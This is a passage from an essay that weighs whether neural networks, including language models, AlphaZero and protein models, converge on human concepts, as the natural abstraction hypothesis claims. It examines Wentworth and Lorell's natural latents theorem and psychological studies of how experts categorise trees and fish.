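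Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero and people differ mainly in when they treat a concept as relevant. Beginners learn to control the centre, develop their pieces and bring the king to safety, and these rules shape what they look for later as experts. AlphaZero never learned them as rules. On this account, much of what was new to the grandmasters was how AlphaZero combined and ranked familiar ideas. However, the method favoured this outcome, because the team showed the grandmasters only concepts that could be taught from a few examples.

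Both studies show that a network can acquire human chess concepts without human games. They don't show that the concepts are independent of goals, since AlphaZero and the grandmasters have the same goal and play by the same rules. A threat to the king matters to any player who loses when the king is checkmated. Training the same network on a version of chess in which each player tries to lose all their pieces would show which concepts it still learns. It would surely still learn "this piece can move there", but it might not learn "the king is safe".

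### What a child's camera records

Head-camera video from young children is closer to everyday life than chess or proteins are. Unlike photographs, which people frame, it includes whatever happens to be in front of the child. Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020), in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, trained networks without labels or captions on recordings from three young children. The networks developed high-level visual representations useful for recognizing categories of object.

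In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, Orhan and Lake (2023) trained separate models on each child's video. One of their methods teaches a network to give similar representations to different views of the same image, such as two crops. This method makes no reference to objects or to specific kinds of object, such as chairs or cats, but the models still learned broad categories, with consistent results across children. Later models by Frank and colleagues, trained on similar recordings, sorted photographs of everyday objects almost perfectly.

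A network can therefore learn to tell chairs from tables without the word "chair". This matters because vocabulary is the most obvious way people could pass their categories on to a model. But the researchers chose the categories to test because people have words for them. A network that separated chairs from tables might also separate lit rooms from dim ones, or things within reach from things beyond it, and a test of object names would not detect this. In the study of a single infant's video mentioned earlier, the deeper layers differed from those of internet-trained models, which hints that the overlap is only partial.

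A child's surroundings are also full of objects that people designed to be easy to tell apart. A chair is shaped for sitting, so a network can learn a category based on human goals from appearance alone. The result is therefore weaker evidence for natural concepts than it would be if the categories were clouds, rocks and trees.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

A model that learns directly from the world should learn gravity if it learns any concept, because Newton's law is short, precise and the same for every planet. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned this law.

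The study used an inductive bias probe, which tests how a trained model extrapolates from a small amount of data about a new task, rather than looking for a neuron that tracks gravity. A few examples are consistent with many possible answers, so the model's answer reveals what it already assumes. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should easily work out the forces on a planet from a few examples, because it would already represent them.

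The model predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but according to the summary in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), its representations did not encode Newton's gravitational forces even with a training set of 20 billion tokens.

To see how this is possible, compare two descriptions of a planet's motion around a star:

Kepler: r = p / (1 + e · cos θ)

Newton: acceleration = GM / r²

Kepler's equation gives the planet's distance r from the star at each angle θ along an ellipse, where p sets the ellipse's size and e sets how stretched it is. Together with Kepler's rule that the line from star to planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, it predicts the whole orbit. Newton's equation gives the pull towards the star from the star's mass M and a constant G, and the ellipse follows from it. For a single planet, the two predict exactly the same positions, so a network that represents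 the ellipse does no better on its training task by also representing the force. The two differ only on other kinds of questions, such as how a passing comet would change the orbit.

*From Kepler to Newton* uses this distinction to explain why the force failed to emerge. Its answer is that a network's built-in assumptions guide which model of the world it learns. Newton's law is simpler than a separate ellipse for every planet, but that helps only a learner that favours this kind of simplicity.

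Vafa and colleagues also tested models trained on Othello, a board game, and found that they extrapolated according to which next moves were legal. Two different boards with the same legal next moves are different situations for a player, but not for a network trained only to predict a legal move. The training task can explain why the network treats such boards as the same, but people's interests can't.

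This is a problem for the idea that accurate prediction is enough to produce the concepts a physicist would call natural, but less of one for the natural abstraction hypothesis itself. Astronomers predicted the planets' positions for well over a thousand years without Newton's law, and no one takes this as evidence that gravity is a peculiarly human idea. The network was also small by the standards of 2026.

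### When models write the text

Language models now write some of the text that other language models learn from. If a model wrote exactly as people do, its text would preserve human salience. In the banana example, when writers mention a banana's colour, it is green 74% of the time, and the same would be true of the model's text.

Real models do not imitate people perfectly. When researchers asked 105 models for one-word answers, the models gave the most common human answer more often than people did. This exaggeration could compound if each new model learned only from the last one's text. For example, if each model squared the probabilities of words and rescaled them to sum to one, "green" would rise from 74% of colour mentions to 89% in the first generation and 98% in the second. Rare facts could vanish even without exaggeration. If one text in a million mentions a fact, a sample of a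 million texts has about a 37% chance of missing it, and a model that learned only from that sample could not recover it.

This is a worst case, because developers can mix in human text and choose what their models write about. Machine-written text might even fill some gaps in human writing. The caption writers in Kamath and colleagues' study mentioned what was absent far more often when asked to, and a developer can make the same request of a model millions of times at little cost. The result would depend on what the developer thinks is missing, which is also a matter of human interest, though not the original writers'.

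Reinforcement learning changes the objective itself, from predicting text to earning a high score. One common version looks for a model π that maximizes

average score − β · D(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the model before this phase, D measures how far the new model has moved from it, and β sets the price of moving. The best solution gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(score(y) / β)

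The new model is thus the old one with its probabilities reweighted. Suppose the old model calls bananas yellow 26% of the time and green 74% of the time, and β is 0.5. If "yellow" earns one point and "green" none, the share of "yellow" rises to 72%. If the scoring rewards surprising answers, so that "green" earns the point instead, the share of "green" rises to 95%. Scoring can therefore correct the writers' bias or strengthen it, depending on which answers earn points. Either way, an answer that had zero probability in the old model still has zero probability in the new one.

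AlphaZero is the extreme case because it was not first trained on human data. Its priorities differed from those of grandmasters, but the underlying concepts were often the same. A language model starts reinforcement learning with everything it learned from the corpus, and people then choose its tasks. This phase seems likely to change mainly how much weight the model gives to distinctions it already has, and to add new ones where a task's reward depends on something writers rarely describe, such as whether a long program will run.

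The evidence for this in language models is indirect. Later training may explain why the twelve models that judged generic statements gave danger so little weight, but that study did not test them beforehand. A better test would measure one model's similarity judgments before and after later training and check whether the distinctions that gained weight were the ones that affected its score.

### Convergence without human words

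Networks trained without human writing can still learn human-like concepts, such as binding sites, exons, checkmate threats and chairs. Each of these has a large effect on the training data. A binding site restricts which amino acids can appear there, and missing a checkmate threat loses the game. Representing such things therefore helps a network with limited capacity do well in training, whoever trains it.

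The two clearest failures both involved causes, namely gravity and the control of one gene by another. The networks could predict well from the patterns that these causes leave behind. Biologists learn which gene controls which largely by switching genes off and watching what changes. Newton wanted one law for both planets and falling objects, a broader task than predicting the rest of an orbit. Different learners given a passive record of the world may therefore arrive at the same categories more readily than the same explanations.

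In most of these cases, researchers only tested whether a model had a given human concept. The main evidence about whether people have the models' concepts comes from ESM-2's unmatched features and AlphaZero's unfamiliar plans. AlphaZero shares many sophisticated concepts with people, which is the most impressive agreement but also the hardest to interpret, because AlphaZero and human players have the same goal. The protein models share no such goal with biologists, and at least three-quarters of their features match no category that biologists have written down.

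## Are human-like concepts in language models evidence for natural abstractions?

Protein models and chess programs share some concepts with people, but language models share far more. Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis count this in its favour. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has done the most to develop the hypothesis. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) supports it with three observations. First, people understand one another's words, and babies learn a new word from a handful of examples. Second, neural networks contain much structure that people can interpret, including what look like human concepts. Third, different networks are alike enough for developers to merge them or graft part of one onto another. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that different minds converge on the same concepts by default, at least to a large extent.

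Each observation has another possible explanation. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, a review and critique of Wentworth's work, point out that similarities between human minds are only weak evidence about all minds, because people share a biology and many goals. The study that Wentworth and Lorell cite for human-interpretable structure examined language models, which learn from human text. Their source on merging is about fine-tuned language models, which usually start as copies of a single model and so have a lot in common before merging.

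### Human text as a common cause

Human concepts shape both the text that language models learn from and the human judgments that researchers compare the models with. This shared influence would make the models' concepts resemble human ones even if no other kind of mind had such concepts. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* (2024) describes the simplest form of this rival to the natural abstractions explanation, that learning a human language may just mean acquiring the categories the language specifies.

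In a comment on Wentworth's post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that he wouldn't be surprised if an AI had distinct thoughts about electrons, but that it might have no notion of "easy to understand", because easiness isn't in the environment and the AI may have nothing like effort. Any good language model has this concept because people constantly complain about confusing instructions, so its presence there doesn't tell us whether a mind that had never read human text would have it. A commenter on Wentworth's *The Plan 2025 Update* similarly argues that "love" and "humor" may be natural only for minds built like ours. Language models know a lot about both, but they would learn this from human writing even if the commenter were right.

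The resemblance is evidence against the most extreme alternative, in which human concepts cannot be faithfully translated into an AI system's internal language at all. Wentworth imagines such systems in the same post about Yudkowsky. He gives a weight of about 10–20% to the view that Yudkowsky is basically right and natural abstraction fails. Language models differ greatly from brains, yet they have learned usable versions of thousands of human concepts. This supports a claim that Chan and colleagues list separately, that general-purpose minds *can* learn the same abstractions. It is much weaker evidence that they would do so without people to learn from.

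### What the resemblance is worth in numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much an observation should change a belief. If H is the natural abstraction hypothesis and E is the discovery that a model has human-like concepts, then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / [P(E | H) · P(H) + P(E | not H) · P(not H)]

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the argument. They start from even odds, so P(H) is 0.50.

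| | Model trained on human text | Model trained without human data |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of human-like concepts if H is true | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Chance of human-like concepts if H is false | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Belief in H after finding them | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Belief in H after failing to find them | 0.20 | 0.25 |

A model trained on human text is likely to have human-like concepts even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is false, so finding them raises the probability of the hypothesis only from 0.50 to 0.54. Even if the hypothesis guaranteed such concepts, the probability would rise only to 0.56. In a model trained without human data, human-like concepts would be unlikely if the hypothesis were false, so finding them would raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.88.

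The last row supports the defenders. Language models could have turned out not to have human-like concepts, which would have counted against the hypothesis. But the rival explanation would usually have predicted human-like concepts too.

Testing more language models doesn't help much, because they learn from overlapping text. If human writing explains why one model resembles people, it explains why the others do too. It would therefore be a mistake to treat 20 models as independent evidence and multiply the odds by 0.95/0.80 twenty times, which would give a belief of 0.97.

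Removing human data doesn't guarantee a strong test either. AlphaZero has the same goal as human chess players, so the chance of finding human-like concepts in it if the hypothesis is false might be 0.40 instead of 0.10. Finding them would then raise belief in the hypothesis only to 0.64. The most informative learner would have neither human data nor human goals.

### When one mind's concepts must translate into another's

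Wentworth and Lorell's paper mainly makes a mathematical argument, which doesn't depend on observed resemblances. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a model of the same environment. Their models contain latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that help explain observations. The temperature of a gas is a latent variable for someone who observes only molecules. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers.

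Let X₁ and X₂ be two things that Alice and Bob both observe, such as the molecules in two well-separated chunks of the gas. The theorem assumes agreement on observables, meaning that Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂, though they may have different reasons for those probabilities.

It also assumes mediation, which means that each agent's latent Λ accounts for everything the two observables have in common:

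P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Once someone knows the temperature, the exact positions of the molecules in one chunk say nothing more about those in the other.

Alice's latent needs one further property, redundancy. She must be able to calculate it from either observable alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Temperature also has this property, at least approximately, because measuring either chunk reveals it. A latent with both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent.

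According to the theorem, if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob could be using. To see why, suppose we know the value of Bob's latent. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are then independent. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, because both are Alice's latent. Two independent quantities are always equal only if neither varies, so the value of Bob's latent determines the value of Alice's.

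Only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once he knows X₁. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents have natural latents, each latent is a function of the other.

The guarantee weakens gradually when the conditions hold only approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always match. Someone who saw only the second batch would be uncertain about the first result by 0.058 bits on average. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the first result to within about 0.12 bits.

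The proof does not refer to what Alice and Bob want or how their minds work, which makes it the paper's best argument for convergence. But its guarantee holds only if Alice and Bob observe the same things.

### Flowers seen and flowers described

To see why that matters for text, suppose that every flower species in a valley has three properties, each as if decided by a separate coin toss. Property A is whether its petals are red or white. B is whether they have an ultraviolet pattern, which people can't see. C is whether local custom reserves the flower for weddings or funerals.

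Two cameras that detect ultraviolet light photograph a flower. Both pictures show A and B, and each has details the other lacks, such as a passing insect. Two villagers also write about the flower. Both mention A and C, and each adds different remarks.

| | Two pictures | Two texts |
|---|---|---|
| Colour (A) | In both | In both |
| Ultraviolet pattern (B) | In both | In neither |
| Custom (C) | In neither | In both |
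| Natural latent | (A, B) | (A, C) |

For the pictures, A alone would fail the mediation condition, because two pictures of a red flower still show the same ultraviolet pattern. Adding the insect would break redundancy, because only one picture shows it. The natural latent is therefore (A, B). The same reasoning gives (A, C) for the texts.

The theorem applies within each column. Any two learners that meet its conditions for the pictures will both capture (A, B), whatever their goals, and any two that meet them for the texts will both capture (A, C). It doesn't guarantee that a learner trained on pictures and one trained on texts will capture the same distinctions, since the texts leave out B and add C. A learner that knows (A, B) still has a full bit of uncertainty about C, and one that knows (A, C) has the same uncertainty about B.

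A researcher who compared language models with the villagers would find perfect agreement on both properties, even after testing a thousand more models. Because one of the two properties is a custom, this agreement would be weaker evidence of convergence than it appears.

If the two observables are instead one picture and one text, they share only A, so A is the natural latent. Researchers found roughly this pattern in real image and language models, which agree about broad categories but much less about detail. Photographers could inflate that agreement. If people photographed wedding flowers in bouquets and funeral flowers in wreaths, C would be visible in the pictures too, and the natural latent between picture and text would become (A, C).

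Defenders can reply that customs are part of the world, so a learner that watched enough weddings would discover C without reading a word. Another commenter on Wentworth's post about Yudkowsky argues similarly that any system that predicts things closely tied to human behaviour will need to represent what people value. This is plausible, and it would make C a natural concept for anyone who has to predict the villagers. But a language model constantly predicts people, so we can't tell from its concepts what a mind with no need to predict people would learn.

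In AXRP's podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, the host imagines a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth agrees that the abstractions an observer learns may then depend on where the observer stands. Human text is like one of those broadcasts, in that learners who all receive it can agree with one another without having learned what the other broadcast carries.

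### How to divide the world into parts

A natural latent doesn't always exist. Suppose each camera got the flower's colour wrong one time in ten. A single picture would leave about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the colour. By the same calculation as for Carol's coin, the theorem would guarantee only that another agent's latent leaves at most 0.94 bits of uncertainty about the colour, out of a possible one bit.

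Larger parts can solve this problem. Wentworth and Lorell suggest treating the first 500 and the last 500 rolls of a die as the two observables, because either set gives a good estimate of the die's bias while a single roll does not. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* suggests a similar solution for dogs, which is to compare large groups of them. One dog may have three legs, so nobody can learn from a single dog how many legs dogs usually have.

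But to collect a group of dogs, somebody must already know what counts as a dog. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* has a related worry, that the argument is circular because it starts with "dogs are things" and works backwards. The commenter prefers the example of thermodynamics, which began with observations about heat and only later arrived at its abstractions. Language models don't help settle this, because writers have already grouped the animals for them by using the word "dog".

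Chan and colleagues give a simpler example of how much the choice of parts matters, in which two particles are always on the same side of a line. If the observables are the two positions, either one shows which side the particles are on, so this information is redundant. A physicist might instead describe the same system by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The distance doesn't indicate which side they are on, so that information is no longer redundant.

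Physics may favour some ways of dividing a system into parts over others. On the AXRP podcast, Wentworth stresses that things interact directly only with their neighbours in space and time, which is a reason to treat separate regions as the parts. This works well for a gas, but the equivalent for a corpus is less clear. The parts might be words, sentences, documents or writers, and people decided where each begins and ends.

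Even when a translation exists between two agents' concepts, it may not be usable. Chan and colleagues note that information theory ignores how a mind encodes what it knows. One agent's latent could be a function of another's in the way a message is a function of its encrypted form, so nobody without the key could compute it. Wentworth similarly told AXRP that a system could behave perfectly while encrypting everything on the way in and decrypting it on the way out. He therefore expects convergence to come from a preference for robust solutions, not from good performance alone. Language models provide useful evidence on this point because simple classifiers can read many concepts from their internal activity, so the networks evidently don't scramble what they learn, at least when they learn it from people.

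### Do the concepts come before the words?

Defenders can also argue that human language inherited its concepts from the world. Their best evidence is how quickly children learn words. A baby who hears "apple" once or twice while looking at an apple soon uses the word correctly. On the AXRP podcast, Wentworth estimates that there are about 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort images into apples and everything else. Each labelled example supplies at most one bit of information, so finding the right way by elimination would take about 2^1,000,000 examples. The baby must therefore have narrowed the possibilities to a few candidate concepts before hearing the word. If so, words are labels for concepts that people already had, and language models can learn those concepts from human text.

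The counting argument is sound, and it shows that vocabulary can't be the only source of human concepts. But it doesn't show where the candidate concepts come from. They might be natural abstractions that any learner would find, or they might result from the eyes, hands and needs that babies share with the adults who teach them. Either would narrow an enormous set of possibilities to a manageable one. Chan and colleagues say only that such learning suggests natural abstractions "at least among humans".

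Languages also adapt to their learners. A word that children could not pick up from a few examples would have trouble surviving from one generation to the next. The words that remain are therefore easy for human children to learn, and they reflect how children learn as well as the things they name.

The networks trained without labels on children's head-camera video offer some independent support. They suggest that a nonhuman learner can form candidate concepts before it has any words, at least for objects that people designed to be easy to tell apart.

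Language models add almost nothing to this argument. They don't learn "apple" from one or two examples, and a model trained only on text has no earlier experience of apples from which to form a candidate concept. If children's concepts are natural, a language model will inherit natural concepts, but the evidence that they are natural comes from the children.

### Is a good vocabulary a good summary of the world?

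A related reply is that speaking takes time and effort, so language has to compress the world well. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to communicate can look for natural latents and use words to refer to them. Their theorem shows that any latent that mediates between two observables must contain all the information in the natural latent, if there is one, so the natural latent is the smallest one that mediates between them. They therefore expect systems with limited bandwidth to use natural latents often, though they describe this as an intuition, not a result.

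However, a limit on length doesn't determine which facts about a flower people should mention. If the villagers had room for only one bit, a painter would want it to give the colour, a wedding guest the custom, and a bee, if it could talk, the ultraviolet pattern. All three choices would be equally short and perfectly efficient.

Defenders of natural abstractions can favour one summary over the others only if different minds have similar things to predict. The hairs of a cat have no lasting effect at a distance, so Chan and colleagues expect a fleeing mouse to track only the cat's position and direction. According to Wentworth's "telephone theorem", a precise version of this idea, information that passes through a long enough chain of neighbouring regions is either conserved perfectly or lost.

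This is a good reason to expect wide agreement about where cats are. It is less helpful for most other words, because the theorem applies in the limit of infinite distance. Chan and colleagues point out that the rotation of a gear matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. Most useful concepts apply at intermediate distances, where much information survives and different minds can use different parts of it. The ultraviolet pattern, for example, reaches the villagers' eyes just as the colour does, but their eyes don't respond to it.

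Custom may also partly follow nature. Suppose the villagers chose wedding flowers partly because bees liked them, so the custom matched the ultraviolet pattern in nine species out of ten. Texts about weddings would then carry about 0.53 bits of information about a pattern no villager had ever seen. The more closely human interests follow the structure of the world, the less the filter distorts what models learn. How closely they do so is an empirical question that we can't settle by appealing to the need for brevity.

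As the banana example showed, good words for colours don't guarantee a representative corpus. Compression could explain why a model learns sensible categories, but not why it would weight them correctly.

### A fixed menu of concepts

Defenders of natural abstractions can accept that human interests shape language, but say that those interests only select among natural concepts. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but will form one after seeing a few examples. On this view, a mind's environment and goals determine which natural concepts it learns, but do not change the concepts. Learning from human writing would therefore leave gaps in a language model's knowledge without making the rest peculiarly human.

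This requires the available concepts to be discrete. Chan and colleagues give the example of a gear with a rotation speed and a temperature. A mind could track these two quantities or a mixture of them, such as twice the speed plus three times the temperature. The proportions can vary smoothly, so there are infinitely many mixtures. According to the hypothesis, most minds will settle on speed and temperature, perhaps with slight differences depending on their values and surroundings. Chan and colleagues noted in 2023 that no theorem showed this, because the mathematics defined all the redundant information at once and didn't divide it into individual concepts.

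The 2025 theorem doesn't close this gap. In the flower example, one mind might sort flowers by colour and by ultraviolet pattern. Another might sort them by colour and by whether they belong to the group "red with a pattern or white without one". Each can work out the other's categories exactly, so under the theorem both have the same natural latent. Most people would still find the second mind's concept strange. To rule it out, defenders of natural abstractions need a further principle, such as a preference for simple categories or a way of dividing the flower so that the pattern is shared between parts while the colour is not.

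Language models can't show whether there is a short list of natural concepts for learners to choose from. They would pick up human writers' concepts whether those came from such a list or from a continuous range in which people happened to settle on one point. A better test would train many networks on the same data, not filtered through human writing, but for different tasks, and then compare the concepts they learned. If the list exists, the concepts should fall into a few distinct clusters as the tasks change, instead of shifting gradually with them.

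## Does the filter show that concepts depend on goals?

Psychologists can run a rough version of this test by comparing the categories formed by people with different jobs, such as landscapers and botanists, who look at the same trees for different reasons. But interests can affect a concept in three ways, and only one of them makes the concept itself depend on goals.

Interests can determine which parts of the world people have concepts for. Someone who prunes trees for a living has a concept of the branch collar, the swelling where a branch joins the trunk, because cutting into it damages the tree. Most people have never noticed it, but they could learn to recognize it in a minute.

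Interests can also determine how finely people categorize things. Many students would call a bur oak and a white oak just "trees", while an expert tells them apart. The student and the expert don't disagree, because the student's category contains both of the expert's.

Finally, interests can determine what a concept covers. A weed is a plant that somebody does not want. A dandelion is a weed to someone with a lawn and a crop to someone who sells salad leaves, even if they agree on every fact about how dandelions grow.

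To state the difference exactly, let c(x, g) be whether a thing x falls under a concept for someone with interests g. The concept is goal-relative in the strong sense if there is some x, and two sets of interests g and g′, for which

c(x, g) ≠ c(x, g′)

"Weed" meets this condition, but "branch collar" does not, because a person's interests affect only whether they have the concept, not which swellings it covers.

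A language model could lack some concepts and have only coarse versions of others even if all its concepts were natural. Showing that its concepts depend on goals requires evidence that ordinary concepts such as "tree", "fish" or "blue" are more like "weed" than they seem.

### Pressure and the single molecule

A gas contains too many molecules to track individually, but its pressure, volume and temperature summarize nearly everything we can predict about its later behaviour. In a published conversation with Wentworth, a critic suggested that pressure seems natural only because people care about large-scale patterns. Someone who cared about the exact position of one molecule might have no use for pressure.

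Wentworth replied that the three numbers would still be the right summary. Tiny errors in measuring the molecules grow so quickly that only the information in those numbers helps predict where one molecule will be much later. He allowed an exception for someone who wanted to know only a very fine digit of the molecule's position. That person could do no better than guess, and so would need no summary.

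This shows that the three numbers are enough, but not that the person needs all of them. After a while, the molecule is about equally likely to be anywhere in the container, whether the gas is hot or cold, so the temperature doesn't help locate it. The critic made essentially this objection, that knowing the pressure need not help anyone find the molecule. If the person cared about the molecule's speed instead, the temperature would matter, because molecules move faster in a hotter gas. So goals affect which of the numbers are worth keeping, but the example gives no reason to replace temperature with some other quantity.

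Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, gives a formula that includes both points. It scores a summary by how badly it answers a set of questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on:

loss = Σ_i p(Q_i) · D[Q_i(real system) ‖ Q_i(best guess from the summary)]

Here p(Q_i) is the weight of each question, and D measures how far the answer based on the summary is from the real one. The best guess assumes nothing beyond what the summary contains. Interests affect the loss through p(Q_i), so a summary is good or bad only "relative to the queries one makes of it". The size and shape of the container are enough for a loss of about zero if every question is about the molecule's position, but not if some questions are about its speed.

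Millidge also suggests, on intuitive grounds, that some summaries will help answer many questions, because large numbers of random interactions preserve a few kinds of information and destroy the rest. On this view, how good an abstraction is depends in principle on one's goals, but the best abstractions may hardly change across a wide range of goals.

In the same conversation, Wentworth accepted that natural abstractions depend on what an observer can measure, and possibly on what the observer wants to predict. He thought this mattered less for highly capable minds. Preparing for needs that aren't yet known helps with some goals. If the players of a game learn only near the end what counts as winning, for example, they do best to gather resources, information and general-purpose tools until then. A mind that has learned to do this will already have many abstractions and can learn others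 when it needs them.

This is a good argument that a capable mind *can* learn another mind's concepts, but not that it will use them. For example, someone who learns what a "branch collar" is may never think of it again.

### A board without a pattern

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood argues that when minds share abstractions, it is almost entirely because they are alike. The clearest argument uses an imagined game on a six-by-six board of black and white pixels. A player sees the whole board, moves a cursor one pixel at a time, and can flip the pixel under it. Two systems play it with the same senses and the same need to keep their programs short, but with different scoring rules.

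System A earns a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. System B earns a point for each white pixel on the outer rim and each black pixel in the middle square. Harwood expects A to learn the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B to learn "rim" and "middle", because these concepts shorten their programs.

Each half of the board has ten rim pixels and eight middle ones, so knowing which half a pixel is in gives no information about whether it is on the rim. Neither pair of concepts is a finer or coarser version of the other. Only the systems' goals differ, so this is a stronger example than the gas.

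Harwood did not train the systems, but the prediction is very plausible. The example's main limitation is that the board starts in a random configuration, so the colour of one pixel gives no information about the colour of any other. The systems therefore have no pattern to discover except the one in their scoring rules. The example shows that goals determine concepts when the world contains no other patterns to base them on. If the pixels on the rim usually changed colour together, A would also have a reason to notice the rim, because doing so would help it predict the board.

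A might also need B's concepts if both played on the same board. Representing the rim and the middle could then help A predict B's moves, even though neither earns A any points. Language models are in a similar position because they have to predict people who have goals.

Wentworth replied to Harwood that minds with different goals should still converge, and that finding they don't would be one of the clearest ways to refute the hypothesis. He added that their goals must reward general-purpose abilities and that the minds must actually acquire them. In his view, each environment offers a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions. A very capable mind can use nearly all of them, while a weaker or more specialized one uses a subset. Minds with similar senses and goals use more similar subsets.

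His example is that people can't see infrared, ultraviolet or radio waves, but all of these became useful concepts as human abilities grew. This is a good answer to Harwood's point about senses, but weaker evidence about goals, since everyone who developed radio was human.

The reply also lets a defender dismiss any case where two systems have different concepts, by saying that at least one was too weak or too specialized to count. To prevent this, researchers would have to measure a system's general ability without looking at its concepts. Harwood reports that the researcher Alex Altair suggested a more precise claim, that small changes in goals might change a system's abstractions only slightly, so that large changes in abstractions would require extremely different goals. Concepts would still depend on goals, but there would be a limit on how much.

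### The same trees, sorted for different reasons

In *Tall is typical* (2000), Lynch, Coley and Medin describe a study they published with Scott Atran in 1997. They asked 24 tree experts from the Chicago area to sort cards with the names of 48 trees, grouping the trees that "go together by nature". The experts then combined their groups into larger ones, split them into smaller ones, and explained each choice.

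Some of the experts were taxonomists, who mostly work in research and education. Others were landscapers, who choose trees to suit a setting, or parks maintenance workers, who plant, prune and remove them. The table combines the sorting results with those from two later tasks.

| | Taxonomists | Landscapers | Maintenance workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-related groups when sorting | None | More than the other experts | Mainly "weed trees" |
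| Chose the more varied pair in disease problems | 86% | 71% | 27% |
| Correlation of "good example of a tree" with height | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Correlation of "good example of a tree" with weediness | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.55 |

Most of the experts' groups followed biological kinds or the form of the trees. The taxonomists' sorting correlated at 0.97 with scientific classification. Landscapers added groups that cut across the biological ones, such as street trees, shade trees, ornamental trees and weed trees. Weed trees cause trouble, perhaps by dropping branches, clogging gutters or growing where nobody planted them.

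The landscapers also had the biological categories. When the team asked them to reason about unfamiliar properties of trees, they relied on scientifically relevant similarities rather than their landscaping groups. This fits Wentworth's reply fairly well, since their purpose affected which set of categories they used. But "weed tree" is an odd item for a list of natural abstractions. The tree of heaven had the highest weediness score, yet only 14 of the 24 experts put it in a group of weeds.

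*Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought* (Coley, Medin and colleagues, 1996) describes problems in which tree experts compare two diseases. In one, the first disease affects a white pine and a weeping willow, the second affects two kinds of birch, and the expert has to say which is likely to affect more other kinds of tree. Someone who reasons from biological similarity should choose the first, because a disease that affects two very different trees can probably affect many others. Maintenance workers usually chose the second, explaining that birches catch diseases easily and that people plant them everywhere, so the disease would have more chances to spread. They drew a different conclusion because they considered different facts, not because they disagreed about what a birch is.

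Experience also affected which trees seemed most typical. Lynch and colleagues asked the same experts to rate how good an example of a tree each species was. The experts gave the highest ratings to tall trees that weren't weedy, not to middling trees, as they would have if they had judged typicality by average similarity. The eastern cottonwood is the tallest species in the set, at about 88 feet, but it came 29th out of 48, and 11 experts had classed it as a weed. Twenty students also rated the trees, almost entirely by how familiar they were.

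This is good evidence that interests affect which members of a category seem like the best examples. It is less clear that interests affect the category itself, since experts can think a cottonwood is a poor example of a tree and still call it a tree. Height also serves no obvious purpose for these experts. The team suggests that it may matter because it distinguishes trees from shrubs, which has more to do with the plants than with anyone's goals.

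Categories of living things are also similar across very different societies. Coley and colleagues compared American students with the Itzaj Maya of Guatemala, who know far more about plants and animals. Both groups were most willing to generalize at the level of "oak" or "trout" and much less willing at the level of "tree" or "fish". In *The Native Mind*, Medin and Atran conclude from a wide range of studies that the levels at which people classify living things vary little between cultures. They quote Darwin's remark that this classification is "not arbitrary like the grouping of stars in constellations".

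### What people know and what they think of first

People in different jobs learn different things as well as having different goals. Medin, Ross and colleagues tried to hold knowledge constant in *Folkbiology of Freshwater Fish* by comparing two groups of experienced fishermen in Wisconsin. Sixteen were Menominee, a Native American people, and 16 were from the mostly European-American population nearby. Both groups fished for much the same species with similar methods, and had about 40 years of experience on average. But the Menominee cared more about fishing for food, and the others more about sport.

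Everyone sorted the names of 44 local fish into categories and explained their choices. The two groups of fishermen sorted the fish in broadly similar ways but gave different reasons.

| Share of explanations | Menominee | Majority culture |
|---|---|---|
| Biological kind or appearance | 33% | 62% |
| Where or how the fish lives | 40% | 6% |
| Use or value to people | 27% | 32% |

The large difference in the middle row reflects what came to mind first, not how much the fishermen knew about where fish live. When the team asked 14 men from each group to sort fish by shared habitat, it found no difference between the groups. A model trained only on what the majority-culture fishermen volunteered could therefore capture less than they know about rivers and lakes.

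The two groups did draw the boundary of one category differently. Many majority-culture fishermen put suckers in a group of undesirable or "garbage" fish, but Menominee fishermen did not consider suckers garbage. Both groups were looking at the same fish, so "garbage fish" is goal-relative in the strong sense, like "weed".

### Categories made for a purpose

People can create such categories whenever they need one. *Ad hoc categories* (Barsalou, 1983) gives the example of things to sell at a garage sale. An old lamp, a tricycle and a box of records share almost nothing except that their owner might get money for them. Most ordinary categories are based on properties that occur together, as feathers do with wings and beaks. Barsalou found that ad hoc categories are much less established in memory than ordinary ones like "fruit".

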